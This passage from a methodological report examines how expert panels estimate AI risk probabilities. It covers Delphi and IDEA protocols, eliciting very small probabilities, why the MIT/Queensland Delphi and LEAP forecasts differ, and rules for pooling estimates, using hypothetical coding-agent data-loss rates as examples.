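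For the probability of a single event, such as whether a government will release a particular prisoner by April, Hanea and colleagues drop the fourth part. The event either happens or doesn't, so nobody can check whether its "true probability" was inside the range. They still ask for the bounds, mainly to make people think harder about the best guess. A range for the share of 20,000 tasks in which an agent deletes data can be checked, because the company can eventually count the deletions.

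Experts who choose their own confidence levels give ranges that are not comparable, so the organiser rescales them. For a common level of 90% and a stated confidence of c%, the linear method gives

new low = best − (best − low) × 90/c
new high = best + (high − best) × 90/c.

Suppose an expert gives a lowest value of 0.1%, a highest value of 2% and a best guess of 0.5%, with 70% confidence. Rescaling to 90% confidence multiplies the distance from the best guess to each bound by 90/70, or about 1.29. The new high is 0.5 + 1.5 × 1.29 ≈ 2.4%, but the new low is 0.5 − 0.4 × 1.29 ≈ −0.01%, which is impossible. Hemming and colleagues, who rescaled to 80%, cut such values off at zero. This is a poor fix for a rare failure, because a lower bound of zero means that the agent might never fail, which the expert did not say. It also prevents averaging the lower bounds on a logarithmic scale.

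It is better to rescale the ratios:

new low = best / (best / low)^(90/c)
new high = best × (high / best)^(90/c).

The best guess is 5 times the low value, and 5^1.29 is about 7.9, so the new low is 0.5% / 7.9 ≈ 0.06%. The high value is 4 times the best guess, and 4^1.29 is about 5.9, so the new high is about 3.0%.

Both methods widen a range in proportion to the confidence level, which probably makes it too narrow. If the expert's uncertainty followed a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, going from 70% to 90% confidence would multiply the range's width on that scale by 1.59 instead of 1.29, and the range would run from about 0.04% to 4.5%. Hemming and colleagues defend the linear method as a simple way of putting ranges on one graph for discussion, and invite experts to correct any rescaled range that doesn't match their beliefs. An organiser who wants to use the ranges in a risk model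 should insist that experts check them.

### Convergence and accuracy

Panel members' estimates usually move closer together over the rounds, but this doesn't mean the panel has become more accurate. Suppose three experts put the agent's deletion rate at 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and the true rate is 1 in 100. After seeing the feedback, each moves halfway to the group's average on a logarithmic scale. Their estimates are now about 1 in 3,200, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 320. The average is still 1 in 1,000, and the expert who was right now gives a rate that is too low.

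The individual estimates have nevertheless improved on average. If the group's mean is m, the truth is t and the estimates have variance s², the average squared error of the individuals is (m − t)² + s². When everyone moves a fraction w of the way to the mean, this falls to

(m − t)² + (1 − w)²s²,

while the group's own error, (m − t)², stays the same. In the example, the individuals' average error falls by 30% and the panel gains nothing. A test of a protocol therefore has to look at the pooled estimate. Agreement is a poor substitute: Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, found in data from past panels that agreement among experts did not predict how well a panel performed.

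The pooled estimates seem to improve in most Delphi studies. Rowe and Wright compared the final answers with the average of people who had not interacted, often the same panel's first round. Delphi was more accurate in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. But only five of those 12 showed clear, statistically significant gains, and two of the five may have used the same data. Another of the 12 found an improvement for *when* an event would happen but not for *whether* it would. Compared with ordinary meetings, Delphi was more accurate in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties and one study in which the result depended on the task. The evidence is also limited because many of the participants were students answering almanac questions, such as the diameter of Jupiter.

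Comparing the first and last rounds can't show that feedback caused the gain, because people may improve just by thinking again. Researchers have tested this with control groups who revised their answers without feedback. In two such experiments that Rowe and Wright describe, feedback was useless or harmful. But the feedback in such experiments was mostly just an average.

In an earlier experiment, Rowe and Wright gave people either no feedback, only averages, or only other people's reasons. Accuracy improved most with reasons. People who saw reasons changed their forecasts less than the others did, but their changes tended to be in the right direction. The evidence on averages alone is mixed. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) cites a 2005 experiment in which either statistics or arguments improved accuracy, and a 2011 experiment by Jan Lorenz and colleagues in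 which statistical feedback made no difference. An organiser should therefore always circulate the reasons, from every expert if possible, since two people can give the same number for different reasons.

It is less clear whether experts should also talk to each other. In the nominal group technique, as in IDEA, people estimate privately, discuss and then estimate again. Rowe and Wright list six comparisons with Delphi, of which two favoured discussion, one favoured Delphi and three found no notable difference.

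Hemming and colleagues tested IDEA with 76 participants, randomly divided into eight groups. The participants predicted 14 measurements on the Great Barrier Reef, such as the density of coral-eating starfish, and the researchers could later check 13 of them. After discussion, the median group's 80% intervals contained the true value 77% of the time, up from 69% before, without becoming wider. Best estimates became more accurate overall in six of the eight groups, though the gains were small.

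Individuals who changed a best estimate moved closer to the truth in 67% of cases, but group averages did so in only 52% (95% confidence interval 44% to 60%). This is roughly the pattern to expect if much of the individual gain came from convergence.

The largest improvements usually came from clearing up misunderstandings. One participant first estimated 60 starfish per tow, apparently confusing the starfish count with the percentage of coral cover, and then revised the estimate to 0.6. The true value was 0.14. Someone on a panel rating AI failures could easily make a similar mistake, such as confusing a rate per task with a rate per year, and one such answer could badly distort the panel's average.

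Hanea and colleagues analysed data from a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence research agency, in which 150 people each answered between 1 and 96 of 155 questions about world events. After discussion, most participants' Brier scores improved and their ranges narrowed. People who commented more also had better scores, though keen participants may have been better forecasters anyway. The narrower ranges had no clear link to activity in the discussion, and the researchers suspect that people became more confident because they saw other people's ranges. Seeing those ranges would be a bad reason for more confidence if the whole panel relied on the same incomplete incident reports.

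Neither test had a control group, so thinking again could explain some of the gains. In *"Vicarious thinking" was a key driver of score change in Delphi surveys*, Fish, MacLennan and colleagues (2020) found that time to reflect was an important reason for revisions, along with seeing other people's scores. *Classical meets modern in the IDEA protocol for structured expert judgement*, a separate analysis of predictions about world events, examined whether discussion makes experts' errors more alike. The loss of independence was modest, and gains in group accuracy made up for it.

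Feedback is riskiest when most people are confidently wrong. In the laboratory experiment *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, participants saw only anonymous summaries of each other's answers but still influenced one another substantially, even on purely logical questions. The accuracy a group reached depended strongly on how tricky the question was. Questions about unprecedented AI failures may well be tricky in this sense.

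### Choosing the panel

Small panels do about as well as large ones. Rowe and Wright recommend 5 to 20 experts, and they cite experiments with panels of 3 to 11 in which size made no clear difference. When Hemming and colleagues pooled all 58 people who had completed both rounds, the result was no better than that of an average group of five to nine. In the error formula b² + σ²/n, adding experts (n) reduces the contribution of their individual errors (σ) but not the error they share (b). If b and σ are each a factor of ten, going from 8 experts to 58 reduces the expected squared error by only about a tenth.

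Cooke found that adding experts improved the statistical accuracy of a panel's distributions but worsened its average percentage error. His data contained a few enormous percentage errors, and each added expert increases the chance of including one. A very large panel, such as a Delphi on AI risks with 272 experts, is easier to justify when the aim is to cover many specialities or compare groups.

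Credentials are a poor guide to who should be on the panel. On the reef questions, neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise correlated meaningfully with accuracy, and participants' peers did not recommend the most accurate people. The participants recommended 85 men and 37 women as experts, yet the median man's 80% intervals contained the truth 61% of the time, while the median woman's, which were slightly wider, contained it 81% of the time. These figures come from 13 questions in one field, so they don't establish a general difference between men and women, but they show that an organiser who relies on recommendations can miss good judges.

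Some knowledge of the subject still matters. Rowe and Wright describe an experiment in which computing and naval staff became more accurate over Delphi rounds on questions from their own fields and less accurate on other questions. They recommend mixing specialities, so a panel for the coding agent might include people who build agents, database administrators, security engineers and someone who investigates outages.

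The people who know an AI system best often work for its developer, which creates a conflict of interest. They may know of unpublished failures, but a high estimate could delay a product they depend on. Hanea and colleagues caution that their favourable results for group discussion may not hold when members want status or have information to protect.

Anonymity protects an employee who thinks the product is dangerous, but it also prevents the other experts from discounting an argument made by someone with a stake in the answer. One solution is for the developer's staff to brief the panel and answer its questions without giving estimates. If they do give estimates, the organiser should report the result with and without them. Suppose six outsiders say 1 in 1,000 and two employees say 1 in 100,000. The geometric mean of all eight estimates is about 1 in 3,200, so including the employees lowers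 the result by a factor of about three.

A developer that chooses the panel and writes the briefing can still influence the estimates, even if its employees are excluded from making them. If the briefing left out an incident, it would mislead every expert in the same direction, and more rounds would not correct the error. An independent organiser should choose the members and be able to ask the developer for its incident logs.

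### Drop-out and cost

Some experts leave between rounds. In the reef study, 18 of the 76 participants (24%) withdrew after the first round, mostly because they had too much other work. Hemming and colleagues suggest recruiting 10 to 12 people per group to allow for this. The people who left had been as accurate as those who stayed, but including their first-round answers made the final pool slightly worse because they had not revised them.

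Drop-out can also look like convergence. If the experts with the most unusual views leave, the spread of answers shrinks even though nobody has changed their mind. Organisers should compare the first-round answers of experts who left with those of experts who stayed, and report any difference.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026) say in *Scalable Delphi* that a three-round Delphi usually takes three to four months, with experts who may each charge several hundred dollars an hour. The NUREG-1150 reactor assessment involved several hundred experts and took multiple years. Panels can take much less time and money. Hemming and colleagues ran theirs in five weeks using a conference call, e-mail and PDF forms, and they think a two-day workshop could be enough.

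Even so, ten experts who each spend eight hours at $300 an hour cost $24,000, not counting the organiser's time. That is more than the $20,000 a year that the invented accounting company expected to lose from billing accidents, so a panel on that question alone would make little sense. Asking about many failures at once spreads the cost, and participants in the reef study answered 21 questions.

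## Asking for very small probabilities

A database administrator on the coding-agent panel may be sure that permanent deletions are rare without knowing whether they happen in 1 task out of 1,000 or 1 out of 100,000. With 20,000 tasks a year, the company would have 20 deletions a year at the higher rate and one every five years at the lower rate. Few people have practice telling such small probabilities apart, so the form of the question can affect their answers more than their knowledge does.

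### What goes wrong below 1%

The simplest problem is rounding. *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (Charles Manski and Francesca Molinari, 2010) reported that people in a large American survey mostly answered in multiples of 5%, and used single percentage points only near 0 and 100%. Someone who rounds to whole percentages has to report 1 in 10,000 as either 0 or 1%. These errors don't cancel out, because nobody can answer below zero. If ten experts believe 1 in 10,000, and nine write 0 while one writes 1%, their average is 0.1%, ten times what any of them believes.

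Some people also write 50% when they mean "no idea", as Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin showed in *Fifty-Fifty = 50%?* (1999). When a national survey asked American teenagers to estimate their chance of dying within a year, the average answer was close to 20%, partly because so many wrote 50%. The true rate was below 0.1%. One such answer can badly distort a panel's average. If nineteen experts say 1 in 10,000 and one says 50%, the mean is 2.5%.

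People may also fail to notice large differences between small numbers. In *Making Low Probabilities Useful* (2001), Howard Kunreuther, Nathan Novemsky and Daniel Kahneman told separate groups that a chemical plant had a 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1 million or 1 in 10 million chance of a deadly accident. The groups judged the plant about equally risky. An expert who reacts this way may treat both 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 as "unlikely".

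The fourth problem affects any survey that offers a list of categories. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people's probabilities lean towards an even spread over whatever categories the organiser happens to offer. They suggest that people start by giving each category the same probability and then adjust too little. A simple model of this, for n categories, is

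stated probability = w/n + (1 − w)p,

where p is what the expert would say without the bias and w is the strength of the pull towards an even spread. If p is 0.1% and w is 0.25, the expert says 5.1% when there are five categories and 2.6% when there are ten. In both cases the number of boxes on the form determines nearly the whole answer. Fox and Clemen found that the bias was weaker in people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

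The same bias makes people overlook failures that are missing from a list. In a 1978 experiment by Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, people looked at a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start and divided the probability among its branches. When the researchers removed several major branches, the share for "all other problems" should have risen to about 47%, but it rose to only 14%. If a panel assigns 5% to "other AI failures", that figure may therefore be very weak evidence of how complete the list is.

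### Scales, odds and reference events

One remedy is a scale with more room for small probabilities. *A New Scale for Assessing Perceptions of Chance* (Woloshin et al., 2000) describes a line from 0 to 100% with a "magnifying glass" that spreads out the range below 1% logarithmically, so that each step down means a tenfold smaller chance. Among about 200 people, the median estimate of the chance of becoming the parent of sextuplets was 1 in 100,000 on the magnified scale, which is clearly closer to the truth than the 1 in 100 given on an ordinary line. Answers about common events, such as catching a cold, were the same on both. Participants did worst when they had to fill in the blank in "1 in ___", a format many found hard to use.

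The response scale also affects experts' estimates. Slovic, John Monahan and Donald MacGregor (2000) asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists how likely a patient was to harm someone. Clinicians whose answer sheet offered more choices among small probabilities judged the same patient less dangerous. Since the cases had no known outcome, we can't tell which clinicians were more accurate.

The largest effect of answer format comes from a public survey that Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside their existential-risk tournament. College graduates who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage had a median answer of 5%. Others saw examples of rare events, such as a death by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower.

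The researchers changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so either could have caused the 750,000-fold drop. The drop also doesn't show how much better the answers became, because a list of very rare events suggests what kind of answer is normal. People with no opinion who pick the middle of a scale from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 million will say about 1 in 30,000, just as they may say 50% on a percentage scale.

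Frequencies such as "20 in 10,000 tasks" help people think about actual cases, but only if the organiser uses the same denominator throughout. Kimihiko Yamagishi (1997) found that people rated a disease that kills 1,286 out of 10,000 people as riskier than one that kills 24.14 out of 100, although the second is nearly twice as deadly.

Comparisons with familiar risks have better support. Kunreuther and colleagues found that people could tell riskier chemical plants from safer ones once they read fairly detailed accounts of other risks, such as fatal car accidents, at different points on the scale. For the coding agent, the organiser can take the comparison from the company's logs. If the agent damages a configuration file in 1 task out of 400, the organiser can ask how many times rarer a permanent loss of 1,000 customer records would be. An expert who says "fifty times" has given a rate of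 1 in 20,000 without having to estimate it directly.

Experts can also avoid judging tiny probabilities by dividing the event into steps. An expert might judge that the agent meets a corrupted record in 1 of 10 tasks, tries to delete it in 1 of 50 such cases, gets past the approval rule in 1 of 20 attempts, and then destroys something the backups can't restore in 1 of 10 of those deletions. The product is 1 in 100,000, but the expert never had to judge anything rarer than 1 in 50. MacGregor's 2001 review of decomposition found that it improves estimates most when people are very uncertain about the quantity, and can make them worse when people already know it roughly. Most of that evidence concerns quantities rather than probabilities of rare events.

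Decomposition can raise or lower the estimate. An expert who has no idea and writes 50% for each of ten consecutive steps ends up with about 1 in 1,000, whatever the event is. Splitting an event into alternative causes raises the estimate. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) found that people put the probability of a random death being from natural causes at 58%, but their separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%. An organiser who divides "the agent deletes data" into eight causes will probably get a higher total than one who asks about it once.

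Every question format influences the answer, so a careful organiser would ask for each small probability in two forms, for example directly on a logarithmic scale and as a chain of steps, and show each expert any conflict between their answers. If half the panel sees the forms in the opposite order, the organiser can also measure how much the form matters.

### The MIT and Queensland Delphi

In late 2025, MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland ran a Delphi study in which experts estimated the probabilities of AI catastrophes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 272 experts from 37 countries. Experts needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk or governance to qualify. The team found them through its own database, referrals and a public self-nomination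 form. Of the 826 people whose invitations the team could track, 163 (20%) completed the survey.

Each expert selected the risks they knew about from a list of 24, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk they selected, they spread 100 points over five severity levels, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how much harm they expected by September 2030. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments keep their existing practices but add no new AI-specific safeguards. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues kept the description of the mitigations short to avoid anchoring experts on a figure, but acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

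The three rounds took place in September, October and November. In the later rounds, the form came with each expert's earlier answers filled in. This saved time but made it easy to leave an answer unchanged. In all, 214 experts (79%) completed every round.

The severity scale covered ten kinds of harm, and reaching the top level in any of them could count as catastrophic. The criteria included more than 1 million deaths, at least $100 billion in financial losses, "authoritarian lock-in" and a total surveillance state. The researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot with six experts, because some risks already caused more damage than that each year. They left the maximum for the level below at $10 billion, so losses between $10 billion and $100 billion don't fall into any level.

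Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years. These are the average probabilities for the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Experts in the area | Business as usual (95% interval) | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% (16.9 to 26.4) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% (15.1 to 27.5) | 12% |
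| Power centralisation | 80 | 18.0% (12.1 to 24.8) | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 16.6% (12.0 to 21.6) | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% (8.9 to 18.1) | 5% to 10% |

With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). All 24 risks stayed at 5% or more.

The intervals in the table show how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not how far it might be from the truth. Saeri and colleagues say the figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". But they compare the figures with the limits in established risk frameworks, and argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable under many of them. That comparison only works if 10% means about the same here as it would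 in a risk assessment for a dam, and nobody has checked whether it does.

It is tempting to add the 24 figures together. Eighteen risks at 10% or more and six at 5% or more give a total of at least 210%, so it clearly can't be the probability of a catastrophe. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least

1 − 0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶ ≈ 89%.

Saeri and colleagues warn against this reading as well. They did not ask for the joint probability, and they expect the catastrophes to be correlated. The categories also overlap. If an AI system helped someone make a biological weapon during a race between developers, the same deaths could count under weapons, dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics. If every catastrophe counted under dangerous capabilities, the chance of at least one would be 21.5%. The panel's figures are therefore compatible with any chance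 from 21.5% to near certainty.

### What the LEAP panel said

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, it asked the panel how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills, within five years, more than a tenth of humanity (about 820 million people today). *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the experts' answers as 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

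The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* also reports the experts' forecasts for particular scenarios. If AI remains a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, the median expert gives a 0.08% chance of such a catastrophe by that year. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the median is 1%. The institute describes the increase in risk as roughly fivefold, which fits its medians for 2050 (1% and 5%) and 2100 (2% and 10%), but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold.

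LEAP has had trouble with percentages too. An earlier question had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario as the best match in December 2030, and a commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, a post about the panel's launch, doubted that the answers were probabilities. An expert who is sure that 30% of the panel will choose rapid progress and the rest will choose slow progress should answer 30% for the rapid scenario, while giving it no chance of being the most popular choice.

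The two surveys differ in almost every respect except the deadline:

| | MIT and Queensland Delphi | LEAP wave 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | September to November 2025 | May to June 2026 |
| Event | Top severity level on any of ten kinds of harm | Over 10% of people die within five years, directly because of AI |
| Deadline | September 2030 | 2030 |
| Answer | 100 points over five levels | Probability of one event |
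| Published figure | Mean | Median |
| Result | Up to 21.5% for a single risk | 0.3% for all AI causes |

The highest Delphi figure is about 70 times the LEAP figure. Some of this gap arises because the business-as-usual scenario rules out new safeguards and LEAP's main question does not. With pragmatic mitigations, the highest Delphi figure is 12%, still 40 times LEAP's.

### How much the definition explains

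The Delphi's "catastrophic" level covers far more than mass death, though press reports have not always made this clear. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opens with a 20% chance that AI will acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do mass harm, with a possible death toll in the millions. But an expert could have put points on the top level while expecting no deaths, only a $100 billion loss. At the $10 million per death that Wisakanto and colleagues use, the Delphi's threshold of a million deaths is equivalent to $10 trillion, a hundred times its financial threshold. The infrastructure criterion includes the example "multiple countries without power", which, read literally, covers the April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal.

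The survey also asked about harm over five years, and an expert might reasonably have added up many small losses. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. Even with slow AI progress, the median LEAP expert expects $25 billion in 2026 and $35 billion in 2028. If losses don't fall in between or afterwards, they will total more than $150 billion from 2026 to 2030. Only part of that will be due to AI, but a routine problem could pass the threshold in this way without any single disaster.

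The death threshold alone could make a large difference. Aaron Clauset found in 2018 that the chance of an interstate war exceeding a given number of deaths is roughly inversely proportional to that number raised to the power 0.53. If AI disasters followed the same pattern, raising the threshold from 1 million to 820 million deaths would divide the probability by 820^0.53, or about 35, reducing 21.5% to 0.6%, which is close to LEAP's answer. This is only an illustration, because nobody knows how the death tolls of AI disasters would be distributed and the 21.5% covers more than deaths.

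Another question in the same LEAP wave provides better evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance of an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, and gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it occurs, will occur by 2031. Multiplying the two gives roughly 16% by 2031, though multiplying medians is only approximate. This is about fifty times the 0.3% that the same panel gave for a stricter definition of an AI disaster.

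This implies that LEAP's experts, if consistent, would have given a probability between 0.3% and about 16% for a single event that met the Delphi's death or financial threshold, since any such event would also meet the looser definition. The upper end is close to the Delphi's figures, while the lower end leaves nearly the whole gap unexplained. Even the 16% covers all AI causes together, whereas the Delphi panel gave 21.5% to one category. The rest of the gap must come from other differences, such as the inclusion of harms to democracy and privacy, the adding up of small losses, or the people and format.

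### Who answered

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. The Delphi's experts also rated only the risks in their own area, which may especially concern them. LEAP has a broader panel, and its *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks.

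Differences between people can easily produce a gap this large. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports estimates from 22 participants in two groups. The concerned group, all domain experts, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments), put it at 0.12%, a 167-fold difference. But the organisers had chosen people because they disagreed, so the result shows how far apart two groups can be without showing how far apart the Delphi and LEAP panels are.

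How much it matters who answers also depends on the definition. The same two groups gave 40% and 30% for a broader set of bad outcomes over a longer period. In LEAP's ninth wave, superforecasters even gave a higher probability than experts (70% against 62%) for the event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. People who disagree about extinction can agree fairly well about lesser disasters, so the Delphi's broad definition may have made it matter less who was on its panel.

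### Mean against median

The Delphi's figures are means and LEAP's main figures are medians, and for small probabilities the two can differ greatly. If 80 experts say 0.3% and 20 say 50%, the median is 0.3% and the mean is 10.2%. This gap can arise even when all the experts understand the question and answer the same one.

The experts disagree enough for this to matter. Saeri and colleagues report that opinions on severity differed most in the tails, and that experts disagreed sharply about how many points the catastrophic level deserved. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts made up about half the total variation in LEAP's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the rest. A mean of 21.5% could even occur with a median of zero, if just under half the experts gave an average of about 43% and the rest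 gave zero. Testing this explanation, unlike the others, doesn't require a new survey, because anyone can calculate the medians from the data Saeri and colleagues have published.

### The effect of five boxes

An expert who spread 100 points evenly over the Delphi's five levels would give 20% to a catastrophe. The two highest figures, 21.5% and 21.0%, are suspiciously close to this, and both their intervals include 20%.

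But most of the other results don't fit a purely even spread. Such a spread would give every risk an average severity of 3.00, while the top risks scored about 3.49. The catastrophe figures also differ between risks and fall by up to 10 percentage points with mitigations, so the experts were responding to what they read. In the simple model of Fox and Clemen's bias, a pull towards 20% also can't raise an answer above 20%. With a pull of w = 0.5, a stated 21.5% would correspond to an unbiased 23%.

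The bias could matter much more for the lower figures. With the same pull, a stated 12.8% would correspond to 5.6%, and a stated 10% to zero. The headline finding that 18 of 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of catastrophe is therefore more sensitive to the bias than the figure for dangerous capabilities. All 24 risks got more than 5%, even AI systems that work less well for some groups of people than for others. One would expect this if few experts left the last box empty and many entered points in multiples of five. But some may have sincerely expected discrimination on a global scale, which the rubric also counts as catastrophic.

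Comparing such answers with estimates for other risks can help to check them. Samotsvety (2024), a team of forecasters, gave a 22% chance that a natural pandemic would kill more than a million people in a single year within roughly the next decade. Past pandemics suggested about 34%. The Delphi panel gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks almost the same probability over a period half as long. If the experts were thinking only of deaths, they rated this AI risk as about twice as frequent as a natural pandemic on that scale. Seeing the comparison might have led some of them to revise their answers, or to explain that they were thinking of financial losses.

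LEAP's format also has a bias. A question about one event has two possible outcomes, so an even spread would give 50%, a stronger upward pull than the Delphi's 20%. The LEAP panel's answers of 0.08% and 0.3% suggest that most members resisted it. We can't tell whether the Delphi panel would have done the same with LEAP's format, because the two studies used different people as well as different formats.

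### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The published results don't show how much of the seventyfold gap comes from each of these causes. The Delphi experts did not give separate probabilities for a million deaths, a $100 billion loss and an authoritarian takeover, and Saeri and colleagues note that experts may have focused on different kinds of harm. LEAP's panel also did not use the Delphi's scale.

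An experiment could vary the definition and the answer format independently. The organiser would recruit people from both panels and randomly assign each one a definition and a format. Some would estimate the chance of a million deaths from AI by a set date, some the chance of any harm on the Delphi's top level, and some the chance that 10% of humanity dies. Within each group, a third would spread 100 points over five levels, a third would give a single percentage and a third would mark a logarithmic scale. To test whether the number of levels affects the answers, the organiser could give some people a version with the two lowest levels merged and the top level unchanged. The probability of a catastrophe should stay the same, and any increase would be due to the answer form. Reporting both the mean and the median for every group would show the effect of choosing one over the other.

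Comparing three formats would require about 210 people, fewer than took part in the Delphi. If experts' answers typically differ by a factor of ten (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale), about 70 people per format would give an 80% chance of detecting a threefold difference between two formats. The same people could also take part in the comparison of definitions.

Such an experiment would explain the disagreement but wouldn't show which panel was right. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that estimates of existential risk don't come from any validated model or method, and that policymakers should not treat them like ordinary forecasts. They don't object to numerical forecasts in general, and Narayanan advises LEAP. Their objection is strongest for events like the death of 10% of humanity, because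 there is no record to check a panel against. It is weaker for an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. LEAP's experts give such an event a fair chance of happening by 2031, so an organiser who asks about both can at least check the panel's forecasts of the smaller disaster.

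## Pooling the estimates

After the last round, the organiser has one estimate from each expert and usually needs a single figure for the risk model. Several rules can combine the estimates. Their results are sometimes close, but for rare failures they can differ by a factor of twenty or more.

Two panels of five illustrate both cases. The first is from a workshop by Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, reported in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025). Five experts estimated how likely a criminal group was to create working malware with the help of a certain AI model, and their final estimates were 60, 55, 60, 33 and 33%. The second panel is invented. Its members estimate the chance that a coding agent will destroy a company's customer database and all its backups within a year at 10, 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.01%.

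### Rules for a single probability

The linear pool is the weighted average of the experts' probabilities,

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ,

where the weights add up to 1. With equal weights it is the ordinary mean. Organisers can also give more weight to experts who do well on test questions, but equal weights require no test data. A trimmed mean leaves out the highest and lowest answers before averaging, and the median leaves out everything except the middle.

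The *geometric mean of odds*, also called the logarithmic pool, averages the experts' odds instead of their probabilities. The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 20% has odds of 0.25. The organiser multiplies the n experts' odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result, o, back into a probability, o/(1 + o). This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds.

A geometric mean of the probabilities themselves would be simpler but inconsistent, because the pooled probabilities of success and failure may not add up to 100%. On the malware panel they would be 46.4% and 50.3%, which add up to 96.7%.

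| Rule | Malware panel | Database panel |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool (mean) | 48.2% | 2.2% |
| Mean without the highest and lowest answer | 49.3% | 0.40% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 48.0% | 0.26% |
| Median | 55% | 0.1% |

Only the median stands out on the malware panel, because the experts form two camps and the higher camp has one more member. If one of the experts who said 60% had said 33%, the median would have dropped from 55% to 33%, and the mean only to 42.8%. On a split panel, one ordinary answer can move the median a long way, even though people often recommend the median because one extreme answer can't move it far.

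On the database panel, the mean is 22 times the median. If losing the database would cost $10 million, the expected loss is about $224,000 a year using the mean, $26,000 using the geometric mean of odds and $10,000 using the median. A company that could prevent the loss for $50,000 a year should pay to do so only if it uses the mean.

### Why the rule matters most for rare events

Experts who disagree about a likely event might give estimates of 33% and 60%, which differ by less than a factor of two. For a rare event, their estimates can easily differ by a factor of a thousand, and the mean then depends almost entirely on the highest ones. On the database panel, the 10% estimate accounts for 89% of the sum of the estimates. If that expert had said 20%, the mean would have risen to 4.2% and the geometric mean of odds to only 0.30%, while the median would not have changed.

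The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to very low answers. If the lowest answer were 0.0001% instead of 0.01%, the mean would still be 2.2%, but the geometric mean of odds would fall from 0.26% to 0.10%. If any answer were zero, the geometric mean of odds would also be zero.

Researchers usually replace zeros with a small number, and the choice of number matters. *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022), a study of geopolitical forecasts, changed every 0 to 1%. That does little harm when most answers are well above 1%. On the database panel, if the expert who said 0.01% had said 0 and the organiser had changed it to 1%, the geometric mean of odds would have risen to 0.64%, even though the expert had given a lower estimate.

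A rough formula gives the size of the gap between the rules. If small probabilities follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the mean of a large panel exceeds the geometric mean by a factor of about

e^(σ²/2),

where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithms of the answers. If the experts typically differ by a factor of two (σ = 0.69), the mean is only 1.27 times as high. If they typically differ by a factor of ten (σ = 2.3), it is about 14 times as high, and a panel centred on 1 in 100,000 has a mean of about 1 in 7,000.

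### When a lone high estimate is information

Suppose one expert says 1% and another says 10%. The geometric mean of odds gives 3.2%, and averaging the probabilities gives 5.5%. The blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* uses this example to argue for averaging the probabilities. This is reasonable if one of the two experts is right and you can't tell which, because the probability is then equally likely to be 1% or 10%, which makes 5.5% overall. By the same reasoning, the correct figure for the database panel is 2.2% if each of its five members is equally likely to be the one who is right.

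But perhaps all five have the same evidence and differ only in how they turn a vague feeling into a number. The differences are then noise, and Satopää and colleagues point out that noise pushes the average of small probabilities upwards. If the true chance were 1 in 100,000 and the tenfold differences in the example above were all noise, the mean would be 14 times too high, but the geometric mean of odds would be about right.

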